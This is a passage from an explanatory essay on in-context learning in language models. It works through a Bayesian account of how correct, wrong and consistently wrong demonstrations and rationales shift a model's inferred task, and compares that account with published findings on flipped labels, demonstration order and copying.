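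The experiment involved no written reasoning, so it does not show how a model treats a wrong number at the end of a GSM8K demonstration. But the same method could test whether the model still represented the correct answer when Zhang and colleagues shuffled the final answers on MultiArith, by applying the logit lens just after "The answer is" and checking whether the earlier layers favoured the correct number.

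### Inferring the task from the prompt

Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) offered a more abstract account in *An Explanation of In-Context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. The model treats the prompt as evidence about a hidden task, and then answers as that task requires. Qiu and colleagues use a formula of this kind, which for a list of possible tasks *h* becomes:

**p(answer | question, prompt) = Σ p(answer | question, h) × p(h | prompt)**

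The sum runs over the tasks. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a task given the prompt is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of each demonstration under that task. This assumes the demonstrations are independent once the task is fixed.

An invented example with two tasks shows what wrong answers do. One task is to find the difference between two numbers, and the other is to find their total. The demonstrations resemble the grove problem, where the difference is 6 and the total is 36. Assume the following:

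- Before any demonstrations, the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of the difference, because of pre-training, the instruction and the test question.
- The wording of each demonstration's question is six times as likely if the task is to find the difference.
- Under either task, the fitting answer has a probability of 0.6, and each of eight other numbers has a probability of 0.05. An answer that fits a task is therefore 12 times as likely under it.

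A demonstration that ends in 6 multiplies the odds by 6 × 12 = 72. One that ends in 8 fits neither task, so only its wording affects the odds, multiplying them by 6. One that ends in 36 multiplies them by 6/12, or 1/2.

| Demonstrations | All correct | Wrong, fitting neither task | All give the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.9% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 98.4% | 83.3% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 99.7% | 71.4% |
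| 4 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 38.5% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 3.8% |

The table gives the probability that the task is to find the difference. When the wrong answers have no pattern, this probability is still higher than it was without demonstrations, because the questions identify the task. Consistent errors make finding the total more likely than finding the difference from the fourth demonstration on.

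The number of errors needed depends on the starting odds. At 10,000 to 1, it would take 14 demonstrations instead of four. If the wording favoured the difference by more than 12 to 1, consistent errors of this kind would never overturn it, because each demonstration would add more evidence for the right task than against it.

### Wrong steps and wrong answers

A rationale adds evidence, since each step can fit one task better than the other. Suppose a rationale has three steps, and each changes the odds by a factor of 12, as the answer does in the example. Three correct steps followed by the wrong task's answer multiply the odds in favor of the right task by 6 × 12³ / 12, or 864. Three steps of the wrong method followed by the right answer multiply those odds by 6 × 12 / 12³, or 1/24.

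In this model, errors in the steps matter more than an error in the answer because each demonstration has more steps than answers. This result assumes that the steps are independent evidence and that the wrong steps all follow the same wrong method. If the wrong steps didn't share a method, they would resemble the answers that fit neither task.

The evidence is mixed. In the base-9 addition tests by Zhou and colleagues, inaccurate steps did much more harm than shuffled answers, but on MultiArith, shuffled answers did more harm than shuffled rationales. The example doesn't include a task such as "solve the problem, then state an unrelated number". Adding one would explain the MultiArith result, but only after the fact.

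### What these accounts predict

A Bayesian account can fit almost any result if researchers can choose the tasks and prior probabilities after seeing the result. The account is more useful when its prediction doesn't depend on those choices.

| Finding | Does the Bayesian account predict it? |
|---|---|
| Consistent errors change answers more than random ones | Yes, if the wrong rule is among the possible tasks |
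| Demonstrations made entirely of "xxx" score about the same as none | Yes, because they carry no evidence about the task |
| Invalid rationales without a shared method still lead to valid solutions | Yes, if they still identify the task |
| Strong models gain nothing from demonstrations on GSM8K | Only if their starting odds are already high |
| Larger models follow flipped labels more closely | No, it needs a further assumption about size |
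| Forty demonstrations with random final answers halve accuracy | No, it needs another task in which answers are unreliable |
| The order of demonstrations matters | No, independent evidence has the same effect in any order |

For strong models, the Bayesian account mostly restates the result. High starting odds would explain why demonstrations add nothing, but the main evidence for them is that the model does well without demonstrations. The effect of model size is harder to explain. Jerry Wei and colleagues found that flipped labels change larger models' answers more than smaller models', even though larger models presumably know more about sentiment and might be expected to change their answers less. The account can accommodate this by assuming that larger models also give more weight to the prompt.

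Copying, as Yan et al. and Halawi et al. describe it, is another explanation for some of the same findings. If the model copies from the demonstrations, repeated labels and fixed phrases should spread to the output, and consistent errors should spread more than scattered ones. Copying doesn't explain why text-davinci-002 wrote valid steps when prompted with eight invalid rationales. Those demonstrations contained no valid reasoning to copy, so the model must have drawn on a method from its training.

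The effects of demonstration order conflict most clearly with the simple formula. Kossen and colleagues found that predictions leaned towards whichever labelling rule came last, and accuracy in the film-review test changed when the same kinds of demonstration appeared in a different order. Qiu and colleagues deal with this by giving each demonstration its own weight. If 8 of 32 demonstrations are altered and each counts three times as much as an ordinary one, the altered ones supply half of the evidence instead of a quarter.

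With free weights, however, the formula can match many different results. Qiu and colleagues describe it as an abstraction, not a full account of the mechanism. To make predictions with it, one could estimate each weight by removing one demonstration at a time, then use the weights to forecast the accuracy of a new arrangement.
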